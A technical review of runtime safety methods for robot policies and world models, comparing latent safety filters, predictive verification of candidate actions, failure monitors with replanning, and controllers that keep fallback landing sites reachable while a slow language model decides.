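An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members disagree. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks in the ensemble had all learned from the same drives at normal speed, so their predictions agreed, and UNISafe's uncertainty estimate stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

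Cao and Bansal instead measure prediction error as the distance between each predicted internal state and the one computed from the next camera image. This error jumped when the car reached the patch. Their filter draws a sphere around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value it can find inside. Larger errors widen the search, so the backup policy takes over sooner.

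Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius and adjusts it during the rollout. The radius starts at a percentile of the past errors, such as the 80th if the aim is for 20% of errors to exceed it. In Cao and Bansal's settings, each error outside the radius raises the percentile by four points, and each error inside lowers it by one. These changes cancel out when one error in five falls outside. Unlike the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, this long-run rate holds even if the errors' statistics change. A separate calibration on recorded rollouts caps the radius to keep the search out of internal states that make no physical sense.

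In one simulated test, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. In an example rollout, the plain filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often left the robot stuck. Cao and Bansal suspect that contact between objects makes the ensemble's predictions disagree so often that UNISafe keeps calling the backup policy, which can lead to more unfamiliar states. Their filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention. AEGIS had the same problem on long tasks.

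In another test, a real Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both prevented many failures, while the plain filter prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many rollouts as the new one. Unlike the Jenga test, this test also replayed successful rollouts, so it could show whether a filter interfered needlessly.

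The method can respond to an error only after it occurs, which is too late if the first bad prediction leads the robot to topple the vase. To compensate, it starts each rollout with the largest permitted radius. It also takes about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as UNISafe, but this is still fast enough for the robot's 15 commands per second.

### Different situations with the same internal state

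A world model can also discard information that a filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a ball that moves through a maze containing one extra block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, so the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. Although the block was clearly visible in the images, the world model gave both scenes of every pair practically the same internal state. A filter that used this state rejected the push in both scenes for 484 pairs and allowed it in both for the other 116.

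The overlap is measured by sorting the model's internal states and actions into cells of similar cases, then finding the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If a cell contains nine safe pushes and one dangerous push, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the dangerous push only by blocking all ten. To block every recorded hazard, such a filter must therefore refuse a share of safe actions at least as large as the overlap.

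The team compared three ways to train a filter. The first adds a classifier to a finished world model, the second also uses the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trains a separate image encoder on the safety labels alone. They calibrated all three to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. The last column covers only the episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

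| Source of the internal state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Accepted hazards among those caused by the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals, and collisions fell to 7%. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, largely because they often stopped the ball altogether.

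All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. The first accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, but its overall rate stayed low because there were many wall collisions, which it could detect.

Using more cells lowers the measured overlap, but the separate encoder still does best. All the results come from one simulated maze. UNISafe trains its world model with safety labels, as the second design does, but its model also learns to reconstruct the images, which the maze model does not. This may preserve more of the information a filter needs. If it doesn't, measuring uncertainty won't help, because the ensemble receives the same internal state in both scenes.

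### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

Even when the model is accurate, a movement can have several possible outcomes. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the same movement may serve it neatly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The filters described above average the safety values of such outcomes. If a movement ends with a safety value of 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.62, so the filter allows the movement.

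Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, use the worst plausible prediction instead:

V_rob(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a min_f E[V_rob(z′)]}

The new term, min_f, picks the least favourable prediction f from a permitted set, and E is the average over that prediction's outcomes. The robot therefore looks for the action that does best under the worst prediction. The set must not be too large, or the filter could predict disaster for every action. A prediction is permitted only if it stays close to the world model's own prediction and leads to internal states like those in the recordings. Conformal prediction sets both limits. The same pessimistic predictions can also help the robot choose among several candidate actions, as the next section explains.

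In simulation, a robot arm tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third, with friction and weight varying between rollouts. The DreamerV3 policy failed in 54% of rollouts, both without a filter and with one that used average outcomes. With the new filter, LUCID, it failed in 19%, and its success rate rose from 44% to 73%. Dropping the requirement that predicted states resemble the recordings reduced the success rate to zero, and the robot still failed in 43% of rollouts.

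Seo and Bajcsy also replayed 100 successful rollouts in 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 of the rollouts avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 11 with the average-based filter. But only 34% of the replays with LUCID completed the task, compared with 31% with the average-based filter, so LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

LUCID's egg experiment replayed 20 successful and 30 failed rollouts on a real Franka arm with three spatula surfaces. The failure rate fell from 44%, apparently with the average-based filter, to 13%. LUCID still can't account for outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent.

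### How interventions undermine calibration

Cao and Bansal point out that if a filter relies on recorded rollouts that contain no recovery actions, its own interventions can break exchangeability. Suppose an engineer calibrates the filter's threshold on 100 rollouts in which the arm always moves towards the shelf. When the filter pulls the arm back from the vase, the robot reaches positions that appear in none of those rollouts, and the threshold may be wrong there.

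A monitor that ends the rollout at its first alarm avoids this problem. Until that alarm, the robot behaves as it did during calibration, so the limit on false alarms still holds if nothing else has changed. The problem arises when the robot continues after an intervention. In one simulated test, UNISafe replaced more than a third of the robot's actions with actions from the backup policy.

Recording new rollouts with the filter switched on would add the missing recovery actions. However, if the engineer then adjusts the threshold, the filter intervenes at different moments and the robot's behaviour changes again. It is safer to freeze the filter and then measure its error rate on fresh rollouts. Adaptive conformal inference does not require exchangeable data, but it only controls the long-run average error rate, so it cannot rule out a single error that breaks a vase.

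Mootz and colleagues face a related problem because they calibrated their filters on random pushes, whereas the planner in their final test chose its pushes to reach a goal. The 2% limit therefore doesn't formally apply to the planner, and they leave extending it for future work.

### What can still be proved

If the model and the safety value are exact, reachability analysis guarantees that a robot will never fail as long as it starts in a state with a positive value and hands over to the backup policy in time. A learned filter loses this guarantee because its internal state, predictions and safety value are all approximations. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical assurance covers only the detection of unfamiliar predictions, not the whole filter.

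Seo and Bajcsy recover part of the guarantee by proving that their safety value never overestimates the true one if the world's real behaviour lies within the permitted set. The proof also assumes that the internal state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, which was not true of the world model in the maze. Calibration only makes it likely that the set is large enough to contain the real behaviour, and the training only approximates the worst case.

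Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds their radius. For a ten-second rollout with the settings from their robot experiment, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of steps. This limit is too weak to support a safety claim, and it concerns prediction errors rather than failures. They say that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

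Mootz and colleagues come closest to a guarantee about what the robot does. If the ball can still avoid a collision by braking, the chance that it no longer can after the next step is at most 2%. This limit applies to each step separately, so if a planner proposed ten dangerous pushes in one rollout and the filter's mistakes were independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 18%.

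Their result also requires a backup that works. Braking is simple enough to check, and the ball came to rest without a later collision in all 2,500 rollouts the team examined. UNISafe's backup policy learned to rescue a leaning tower inside the same world model that the filter uses, so an error in that model can cause mistakes in both at once.

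## Checking an action's predicted outcome before taking it (FOREWARN and Back on Track)

A latent safety filter uses its world model to decide whether the policy's next action is too dangerous to execute. Similar predictions can help a robot choose among several actions when most of them are safe but only one or two would get the task done. This procedure, predictive verification, is a form of steering with four steps:

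1. Draw several action sequences from the policy for the same image.
2. Use a world model to predict what each sequence would lead to.
3. Score each predicted outcome against the instruction.
4. Execute the sequence with the highest score, or its first part, and start again.

In the cup example, the policy might produce these five candidates:

| Predicted outcome | Score | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| The wrist knocks over the vase | 0.0 | blocks |
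| The gripper closes next to the cup | 0.2 | allows |
| The gripper pushes the cup away | 0.3 | allows |
| The gripper holds the cup by the rim | 0.6 | allows |
| The gripper holds the cup by the handle | 0.9 | allows |

A shield blocks the worst candidate and allows the other four, two of which fail. Verification selects the last candidate. But if the policy had produced only the first three candidates, verification would select the push, because it always returns the best one available. Verification doesn't replace a shield, because a wrong prediction could give the collision the highest score.

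If each of n candidates independently has a probability p of being good, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 30%, this rises from 30% with one candidate to 88% with six. Selection can't succeed more often than this, and real candidates are rarely independent. If the policy misidentifies which shelf to use, all six may go to the wrong one.

### Describing predicted outcomes in words

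*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to pick the best candidate action. Such a model can apply an instruction that nobody anticipated, but it is bad at predicting what a list of gripper positions will do to a cup. The paper's system, FOREWARN, therefore uses a world model to predict the outcome and translates the result into words.

A diffusion policy controls a real Franka arm and is trained on 100 demonstrations per task. For the cup task, half of the demonstrations show a grasp by the handle, and half show a grasp by the rim with a finger inside the cup. Only the handle grasp is acceptable when the robot is serving water to a guest. The policy can perform both grasps, but it receives no written instruction specifying which one the user wants.

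FOREWARN draws 100 plans, each containing 64 actions and lasting just over four seconds. It groups them by similarity and averages each group, which leaves six plans. The world model, trained on successful and failed attempts, predicts the internal states that each plan leads to. An added network layer converts these states into vectors that the vision-language model (Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters) can process like words. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model to describe each plan's predicted outcome in a sentence, using descriptions they had written for recorded attempts, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". A second query gives the model the six sentences and the instruction, and it picks a plan as in a multiple-choice question.

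The descriptions were correct for 87% of cup rollouts and 75% of rollouts in which the robot picked up a bag of chips. Using the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones raised these figures only slightly, to 92% and 77%. Without the world model, the same vision-language model had to infer the outcome from the current image and the planned actions, and was right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, did no better when given images reconstructed from the predictions. Even with real camera images it reached only 61% and 43%, so it had trouble identifying exactly where the gripper touched the object.

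The table compares FOREWARN with a simple classifier that uses the same predictions but was trained only to tell success from failure under the original instructions. Under the changed instructions, a different grasp is better. For example, the robot should hold the cup by the rim because the handle is covered in oil.

| Task | Policy alone | Classifier | FOREWARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, original instruction | 30% | 80% | 80% |
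| Bag, original instruction | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Fork, original instruction | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Cup, changed instruction | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Bag, changed instruction | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Fork, changed instruction | 30% | 20% | 60% |

The classifier does as well as FOREWARN until the instruction changes, then falls behind. A version of the vision-language model that chose plans directly, without describing them first, also did much worse than FOREWARN under the changed instructions (30% to 40%). The descriptions therefore let FOREWARN adapt.

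The cup results also suggest that FOREWARN improved success by choosing the right kind of grasp more often, without making grasps more reliable. The policy alone succeeded 30% of the time when the handle was the right place to grasp and 50% when the rim was, so it probably picked up the cup one way or the other in about 80% of attempts. FOREWARN's success rate is also 80%. The samples are small, however. The paper reports 20 trials per result, but its error margins match 10, and 8 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate between 44% and 97%.

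Choosing a plan takes 3.7 seconds: 0.1 to predict the outcomes, 1.3 to describe them and 2.3 to choose, so the robot waits almost as long as it moves. Wu and colleagues trace most of the remaining failures to inaccurate predictions by the world model. They also acknowledge that FOREWARN assumes a competent policy, and they leave detecting when no plan is suitable to future work.

### Adding movements the policy did not propose

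FOREWARN needs recordings and written descriptions for each task. In *DREAMSTEER*, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) instead combine three pretrained models, none of which they trained on data from the test environment. The policy, π0, produces five action chunks. The software adds eight fixed movements: short motions in six directions, plus opening and closing the gripper. A world model predicts the next ten steps for each of the 13 candidates and turns the predictions into images. A third model estimates how much progress the images show towards completing the instruction, and the robot executes the candidate with the highest total estimated progress.

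The team tested this on a real robot arm with four objects unlike those in the policy's training data, such as a mustard bottle and a roll of tape.

| Candidates and selection | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| One π0 chunk, no selection | 19 (23.75%) |
| Best of five π0 chunks | 34 (42.5%) |
| Best of five π0 chunks and eight fixed movements | 53 (66.25%) |
| Best of the eight fixed movements | 0 |
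| Random choice from all 13 | 0 |

The fixed movements add slightly more than selection among π0's own chunks does, although they accomplish nothing by themselves. They help when the gripper is close to an object but none of π0's chunks positions it for a grasp. Random choice is a weak baseline because it picks a fixed movement 8 times out of 13, and the arm mostly wanders.

In scenes with several objects, DREAMSTEER also raised the share of trials in which the robot touched or tried to grasp the right object, from 38.75% to 56.25%.

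Cui and colleagues give two causes for the remaining failures. Sometimes no candidate makes progress, so even a perfect ranking can't help and the system needs better candidates. At other times a good candidate exists but a worse one scores higher, often because their outcomes look alike from the single available camera. For example, a gripper in front of the cup can look much like one around it. Fixing these ranking errors requires better predictions, more cameras or a better scoring model.

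For each candidate, the policy takes 0.08 seconds, the prediction 0.59 and the scoring 0.37. The software processes the 13 candidates one at a time, so each decision takes about 13 seconds. The robot needs a new decision every five control steps, so a 200-step task would involve almost nine minutes of waiting. Processing the candidates in parallel would save most of this time, but even a one-second delay can be too long, as CheckVLA's delayed repairs showed.

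### Planning only after an alarm

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the policy run undisturbed until a monitor raises an alarm. A planner then searches for a short correction, after which the policy takes over again. The correction only has to bring the robot back to a situation from which the policy can finish the task.

The monitor's score is a liveness value, which measures how close the policy is to completing the task:

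V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{l(s), V(s′)}

Here l is −1 if the task is complete and +1 otherwise, s′ is the next state when the policy is in control, and γ is a constant slightly below 1. If the policy will finish in n steps, V is about 1 − 2γ^n. For example, if γ is 0.99, V is about −0.2 at 50 steps from completion, 0.3 at 100 steps and 0.7 at 200 steps. V is 1 if the policy will never finish, so higher values are worse.

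Even a successful rollout has a high value at first, because the end is still far away. The alarm threshold therefore starts near 1 and falls almost to 0 over the first 120 frames. The monitor averages the values across five networks and the last three steps to reduce noise.

When the alarm goes off, the planner takes one action chunk from the policy and generates many variations of it. A small world model predicts the states each variation leads to, and the planner adds up the liveness values of those states. It generates new variations around those with the lowest totals and repeats this several times. The robot executes the first few actions of the best sequence, and then the policy resumes control. If the value is still too high, the planner runs again. Unlike FOREWARN, this search can find movements that the policy would not have proposed.

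For the main test, Crosby and colleagues ran π0.5 on ten simulated tasks. It normally succeeds 98% of the time, so they varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects until its success rate dropped to 72.6%. They ran 3,000 trials twice, once with the monitor and planner and once without, using the same starting positions and random seed. The two runs of each trial are identical until the first alarm, so any difference in outcome comes from the intervention. A trial counts as rescued if it succeeds only with the intervention, and broken if it succeeds only without it.

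The success rate rose to 81.5%. The rollout and alarm counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 822 | 2,178 |
| With an alarm | 773 (94%) | 348 (16%) |
| Outcome changed | 369 rescued | 102 broken |
| Changed, as a share of those with an alarm | 48% | 29% |

The monitor misses few failures, but the planner corrects only about half of those the monitor flags. The planner also turns nearly a third of the successful rollouts in which it intervenes into failures. The method still has a net benefit, mainly because the monitor does not trigger the planner in 84% of the rollouts that are going well.

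Across all rollouts, with or without an alarm, the intervention rescues 45% of failures and turns 4.7% of successes into failures. Both shares are higher than for CheckVLA's single repair, though the tasks and disturbances were different.

These shares imply a break-even failure rate, much like the break-even false-alarm rate in RESCUE. If a fraction q of rollouts would fail, the method raises the success rate only if 0.45q is greater than 0.047(1 − q), or q is above about 9%. At π0.5's normal failure rate of 2%, it would lower the success rate by almost four percentage points. That estimate may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the monitor and planner behave the same way on easier tasks. On a task where the policy already succeeded 98% of the time, the monitor fired in only 5 of 300 trials, and the planner turned one failure into a success without causing any new failures.

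Results varied widely between tasks. When the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, it often opened the top one instead and got stuck. By steering it to the correct drawer, the planner saved 86 rollouts that would have failed, but it also caused 5 to fail that would have succeeded. When the robot had to put a wine bottle on the cabinet, the planner saved 9 rollouts and caused 12 to fail.

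Crosby and colleagues also adapted a latent safety filter to the same problem and tested it on four of the tasks. The filter lowered the success rate from 65.2% to 59.2%, whereas their own method raised it to 80.9%. The filter's backup policy had learned to keep the robot in situations from which it could still finish the task, which is of little use after an alarm, when the robot may first have to get back to such a situation.

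On a real Franka arm, the robot had to open the cloth lid of a lunchbox. The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 trials, and with the monitor and planner it succeeded in 60% of 50 trials. The monitor raised no alarm in 16 of the 50, all of which succeeded. After an alarm, 14 of 34 succeeded. These trials were not paired, but at its 40% success rate the policy alone would have succeeded in about 20 of the 50. That suggests about 30 of the alarms were correct and the planner prevented failure in only 10 to 14 of those cases, so repair was the weak point, as it was in simulation.

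Each search takes 108 milliseconds, partly because the world model predicts compact internal states instead of images, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait. The method needs 200 labeled rollouts of the policy per task in simulation and 120 on the real robot. In the main test, the team varied the starting positions in the same way for training and testing. The method still helped when they increased the variation by 50%, gaining an average of 18 points across four tasks when they changed only the arm's starting position and 11.5 when they changed only the objects' positions.

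### Predicting the risk of a proposed action

Back on Track's monitor evaluates the current state, so it may not react until the robot has started to go wrong. For example, the arm may be in a normal position next to the vase, but the next chunk of actions will swing the wrist into it. Predicting this collision requires checking the proposed actions, because the current image doesn't show it.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore compute two risk scores. A detector compresses the current image into a vector z and estimates the risk h(z). A predictor takes z and the proposed actions A, estimates how the vector will change, and applies the same function h to the result:

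Risk now = h(z)
Risk after the proposed actions = h(z + Δ(z, A))

In the vase example, the first score would be low and the second high. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its own threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the predictor uses the actions by replacing them with actions from another rollout of the same task. With OpenVLA, the predictor's balanced accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 66.5%. A predictor trained without action information reached about 60% to 63%.

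The next table shows the results of one training run on LIBERO-10 tasks, with each threshold set for 15% false alarms.

| Policy | Caught by detector | Caught by predictor | Caught by either | False alarms from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 45 of 75 | 58 of 75 | 62 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| π0 | 47 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 3 of 90 |

Each score catches failures that the other misses, but their false alarms also add up, as in Sentinel. With OpenVLA, the combined false-alarm rate was 28%. ReAP's calibration method provides no guarantee for a limited number of recordings, so even the 15% rate for each score alone is only a target.

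The predictions don't extend very far ahead. With OpenVLA, they cover only a single action. With π0, balanced accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 83.7% for predictions of 1 to 30 steps. Giving the predictor the wrong actions increased the error in its predicted vector by only about 7%. It may have learned partly which movements look wrong in a given situation, and only partly what they will cause. That can still be useful for a warning, but choosing between two reasonable grasps requires predicting their consequences.

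ReAP's predictor adds only about 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call. In the real-robot tests, the software recorded alarms without acting on them, so the results don't show whether responding would have helped.

### When the wrong candidate wins

Prediction errors do more harm when selecting actions than when monitoring them, because the search favours actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. Suppose one candidate has a true score of 0.7, which the model predicts correctly. The others have a true score of 0.5, but their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With five such candidates, the chance that at least one is predicted to score above 0.7 is 11%. With 100, it is 90%. Adding candidates therefore makes it more likely that a good one is available, but also that a worse one is predicted to score higher.

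In the task with the wine bottle and the cabinet, for example, the world model sometimes predicted that the gripper had grasped the thin bottle when it had not. The planner selected movements that relied on the predicted grasp, and some tipped the bottle over.

One way to limit the problem is to consider only movements similar to those in the training data, where predictions are more reliable. Back on Track varies the policy's chunk only along the combinations of movements that account for most of the variation in recorded actions. When Crosby and colleagues used generic smooth variations instead, the success rate on four tasks fell by 4.7 points. FOREWARN considers only six plans, all based on the policy's own samples, but this restriction rules out unusual movements that might be the only way to save the task.

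*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the predictions while the robot works. After each action, the software compares the real state with the predicted one and uses the accumulated difference to adjust the next prediction. For example, if the arm keeps ending up lower than predicted, the software shifts its next predictions down. This reduced the prediction error by up to 76.4% without retraining. Combined with a second change, which gives more weight to what the robot's actions can affect, it raised the average success rate over seven simulated tasks to 52%, compared with 40% for the policy alone and 43% for guidance with uncorrected predictions.

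However, at each step An and colleagues apply the same correction to every candidate. The correction can therefore remove an error that all the predictions share, such as the arm sagging, but not one that affects a single candidate, such as the imaginary grasp.

Another remedy is to use pessimistic predictions, as Seo and Bajcsy do in their safety filter. Suppose a grasp by the handle would score 0.9 if the handle is dry and 0.1 if it is slippery, while a grasp by the rim would score 0.6 either way. If the handle is dry 80% of the time, the handle grasp has a higher average score (0.74), but a robot that compares the worst plausible outcomes would choose the rim. This protects against overestimated candidates, though it also makes the robot pass up good options whenever the model is unsure about them.

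The scores can also be misleading, because one that detects failures well may be a poor guide to what the robot should do next. Crosby and colleagues replaced the liveness value with another common measure of progress and kept the same world model and planner. The average success rate on four tasks fell from 80.9% to 67.8%. With the new measure, the planner rescued 152 rollouts but broke 120. They note that such a measure can still detect failures well.

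### Checking always or only after an alarm

In FOREWARN's cup task, waiting for an alarm would not work because both grasps look normal while the robot performs them, and only the instruction makes one wrong. A robot should compare outcomes in advance when it must choose between different ways of doing a task, or when a mistake would be irreversible. It must also have time to do so, since a delay of 3.7 seconds matters little before the robot reaches for a stationary cup but is too long if the cup is sliding.

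Planning only after an alarm makes more sense when the policy is usually right and the planner can do harm. If Back on Track's planner had intervened in every rollout with the same rates of rescue and damage, it would have rescued about 390 failing rollouts and made about 640 successful ones fail. The success rate would have dropped from 72.6% to about 64%. This estimate probably overstates the harm, because successful rollouts that trigger an alarm are likely to be easier to disrupt than the rest.

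An experiment by Crosby and colleagues suggests the same thing, although they did not test constant planning. When they kept the alarm threshold at 0 from the start, so that the planner could intervene before the robot had time to make progress, the success rate on four tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.8%.

An alarm may come too late to act on, as it often did in RESCUE. A compromise would be to check every action chunk quickly and start a search only when the predicted risk is high. ReAP's predictor is fast enough for this, but it would need a low false-alarm rate. With OpenVLA, the combined monitor caught 83% of failures and raised false alarms in 28% of successful rollouts. If Back on Track's planner then rescued 48% of the caught failures and caused 29% of the falsely flagged successes to fail, the combination would help only if more than about 17% of rollouts were going to fail.

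## Keeping a fallback open while a slower model decides (AESOP and FORTRESS)

FOREWARN can take 3.7 seconds to choose a grasp because neither its arm nor the cup is moving. A drone or a car keeps moving while its software computes, so the answer may come too late to act on.

Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 5 m/s when it detects something odd on its landing pad, and a language model needs two seconds to decide what to do. The drone could land in a field 8 m ahead or a parking lot 14 m ahead, and it can brake at up to 2.5 m/s². If it keeps flying at 5 m/s, it travels 10 m before the answer arrives and needs another 5 m to stop, so it overshoots both sites.

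If the drone instead starts braking gently, at 1.5 m/s², as soon as it detects the problem, it travels only 7 m in those two seconds and slows to 2 m/s. It can then stop within another 0.8 m, so both sites are still ahead of it. But if the answer takes three seconds and the drone keeps braking at the same rate, it will have passed the field.

### A fast check for unusual scenes

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which combines a fast anomaly detector, a slow language model and a controller that keeps several fallbacks feasible while the language model runs.

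The detector checks only whether a scene is unusual. An object detector lists what the camera shows, such as "a drone on the red box", and a small language model turns the list and the robot's task into an embedding, a vector that lies close to those of texts with similar meanings. The software compares this vector, e, with stored vectors e_i from normal operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is:

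s = −max_i cos(e, e_i)

The score is −1 if the store contains an identical scene and rises as the closest match becomes less similar. In the main tests, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores of normal scenes. When scoring a stored scene, the software compares it only with the others, because it would otherwise match itself perfectly. The threshold lacks the formal guarantee of SAFE's conformal thresholds, although Sinha and colleagues suggest adding one.

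The detector was 93% accurate on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings when it used MPNet, a language model with only 110 million parameters. GPT-4 was 86% accurate when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered immediately. However, the detector's stored examples covered nearly all the normal objects in the test, and GPT-4 had no such examples.

The detector also depends on a correct list of objects. In a driving simulator, a version with a larger language model was 94% accurate with correct lists but only about 70% accurate with lists from an object detector. The object detector was trained on real photographs, so it may do better outside a simulator. Unfamiliar roads caused more false alarms. When Sinha and colleagues removed the normal recordings of the test routes from the store, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%, and from 5% to 57% for a version that compared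 camera images directly.

### A slower judgement of what the anomaly means

Many unusual scenes are harmless, so after an alarm, a larger language model receives the description of the scene and decides whether the robot should continue or go to one of several recovery regions, such as another landing site.

More accurate models took longer. In the air-taxi test, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 82% of dangerous anomalies and 28% of harmless ones. But on the team's drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. The drone's controller planned only ten seconds ahead, so the team used GPT-3.5 Turbo.

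Newer models have not removed the delay. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured median response times for nine models choosing a route from a camera image. The medians ranged from 1.7 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 22 seconds for GPT-5 Nano.

### Plans that begin the same way

AESOP's controller uses model predictive control, which means that it plans the next few seconds, executes the first action and then plans again. At each step it computes one route to the destination and one to each of the recovery regions it is keeping available. Two constraints link these plans:

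- All plans start with the same action, so the next step towards the destination cannot make the recovery plans impossible.
- The recovery plans also share all their actions for the next K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take.

In the example above, the plans for the field and the parking lot would both begin with two seconds of gentle braking. After an alarm, the controller keeps replanning with whatever part of K remains, so the drone can still reach either site when the model's answer arrives. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone speeds up again and continues to its destination.

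Sinha and colleagues prove that, within the planning horizon, the robot will reach whichever recovery region the language model chooses. The proof assumes that the robot moves as its dynamics model predicts, that at least one recovery plan exists at the start, and that every answer from the language model arrives within K. The robot must also be able to stay in each recovery region indefinitely, as a drone can once it has landed. The proof doesn't cover whether the detector catches the problem or whether the language model chooses well. It guarantees that at least one region is reachable when the alarm comes, but there may be no others to choose from.

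### Testing the wait

The team simulated 500 drone flights with a dangerous anomaly and gave the language model up to 1.5 seconds to answer. The table shows how often the drone reached the region the model chose.

| Controller | Reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Always keeps recovery plans but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

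Keeping recovery plans ready helped little when the drone kept flying at normal speed during the wait, because the sites it could reach changed before the answer came. AESOP's 100% is expected from the proof, whose assumptions held in this simulation. The figure does not measure whether the model chose the right region.

In a hardware demonstration, a drone had to land on a red box. It diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and flew to a holding zone when both were occupied. A keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, but the drone only slowed down until the language model told it to continue. The paper reports no success rate for these flights. The fast check took about 0.05 seconds, so it could run more than ten times a second.

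To choose K, the team sent the language model 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95% of the answers arrived. No answer came late in the flights, but the proof requires every answer to be on time, and about one in 20 would be late. If delays are independent, 20 alarms have a 64% chance of producing at least one late answer, but a lost network connection could delay them all.

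Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do when time runs out. A simple rule would be to choose a default region in advance and go there when K ends, since the robot can still reach it then.

K would have to be longer if a person made the decision. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes using vision-language models to detect hazards for autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization's code requires human oversight of these ships. A person may need much longer than 4.3 seconds to understand the situation, and the ship would have to keep its fallback options available during that time.

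### Reasoning before the alarm

AESOP's recovery regions are fixed in advance, and its controller does not account for semantic hazards on the way to them, such as a burning building on the route to a parking lot where the robot could otherwise land. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with FORTRESS, which does most of its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong.

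During normal operation, it makes three preparations:

1. An engineer supplies a general strategy, such as landing on empty flat roofs. A vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image, and the software stores their coordinates. This takes 5.8 seconds.
2. A reasoning model lists about ten things that could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". This takes between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model.
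3. The software sets a threshold for each failure on the list, which takes four to five seconds.

The thresholds again use embeddings. The distance between a scene and a failure is:

d = 1 − cos(e_scene, e_failure)

The software calculates this distance for many descriptions of safe scenes and sets the threshold so that only a small share of them, for example 5%, fall below it. Any new scene below the threshold counts as dangerous. In an invented example, the threshold for "worker injury" is 0.30, and the distance is 0.35 for a person, 0.33 for a ladder and 0.22 for a person on a ladder, so only the combination counts as dangerous. FORTRESS made the same distinction when it ran on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction.

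The 5% applies to each failure separately, so the false alarms can add up, as they do with Sentinel's two detectors. With ten failures on the list, they could affect up to half of all safe scenes.

When a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS looks for a route that keeps a set distance from everything it classifies as dangerous and leads to one of the stored sites. If it can't find one, it tries another site. Classifying a scene takes about 0.01 seconds, but finding a route takes 1.3 seconds on average.

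At 5 m/s, a drone travels more than 6 m in that time, but the planned route starts from where the drone was when the alarm went off. The drone may be able to brake and hover, but a faster or less agile robot would need something like AESOP's controller to keep a fallback reachable during the delay. Ganai and colleagues did not test FORTRESS with such a controller.

### Prepared judgements against slower models

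Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with language models that judged each scene only when asked. The boat and car scenes were synthetic descriptions, and the ANYmal scenes came from the real robot. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS, best embedding model for each test | 97% | 90% | 90% | 0.01 s |
| FORTRESS, Voyage AI embeddings throughout | 97% | 89% | 73% | 0.01 s |
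| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% | 3.2 s |
| o4-mini | 76% | 86% | 85% | 2.7 s |
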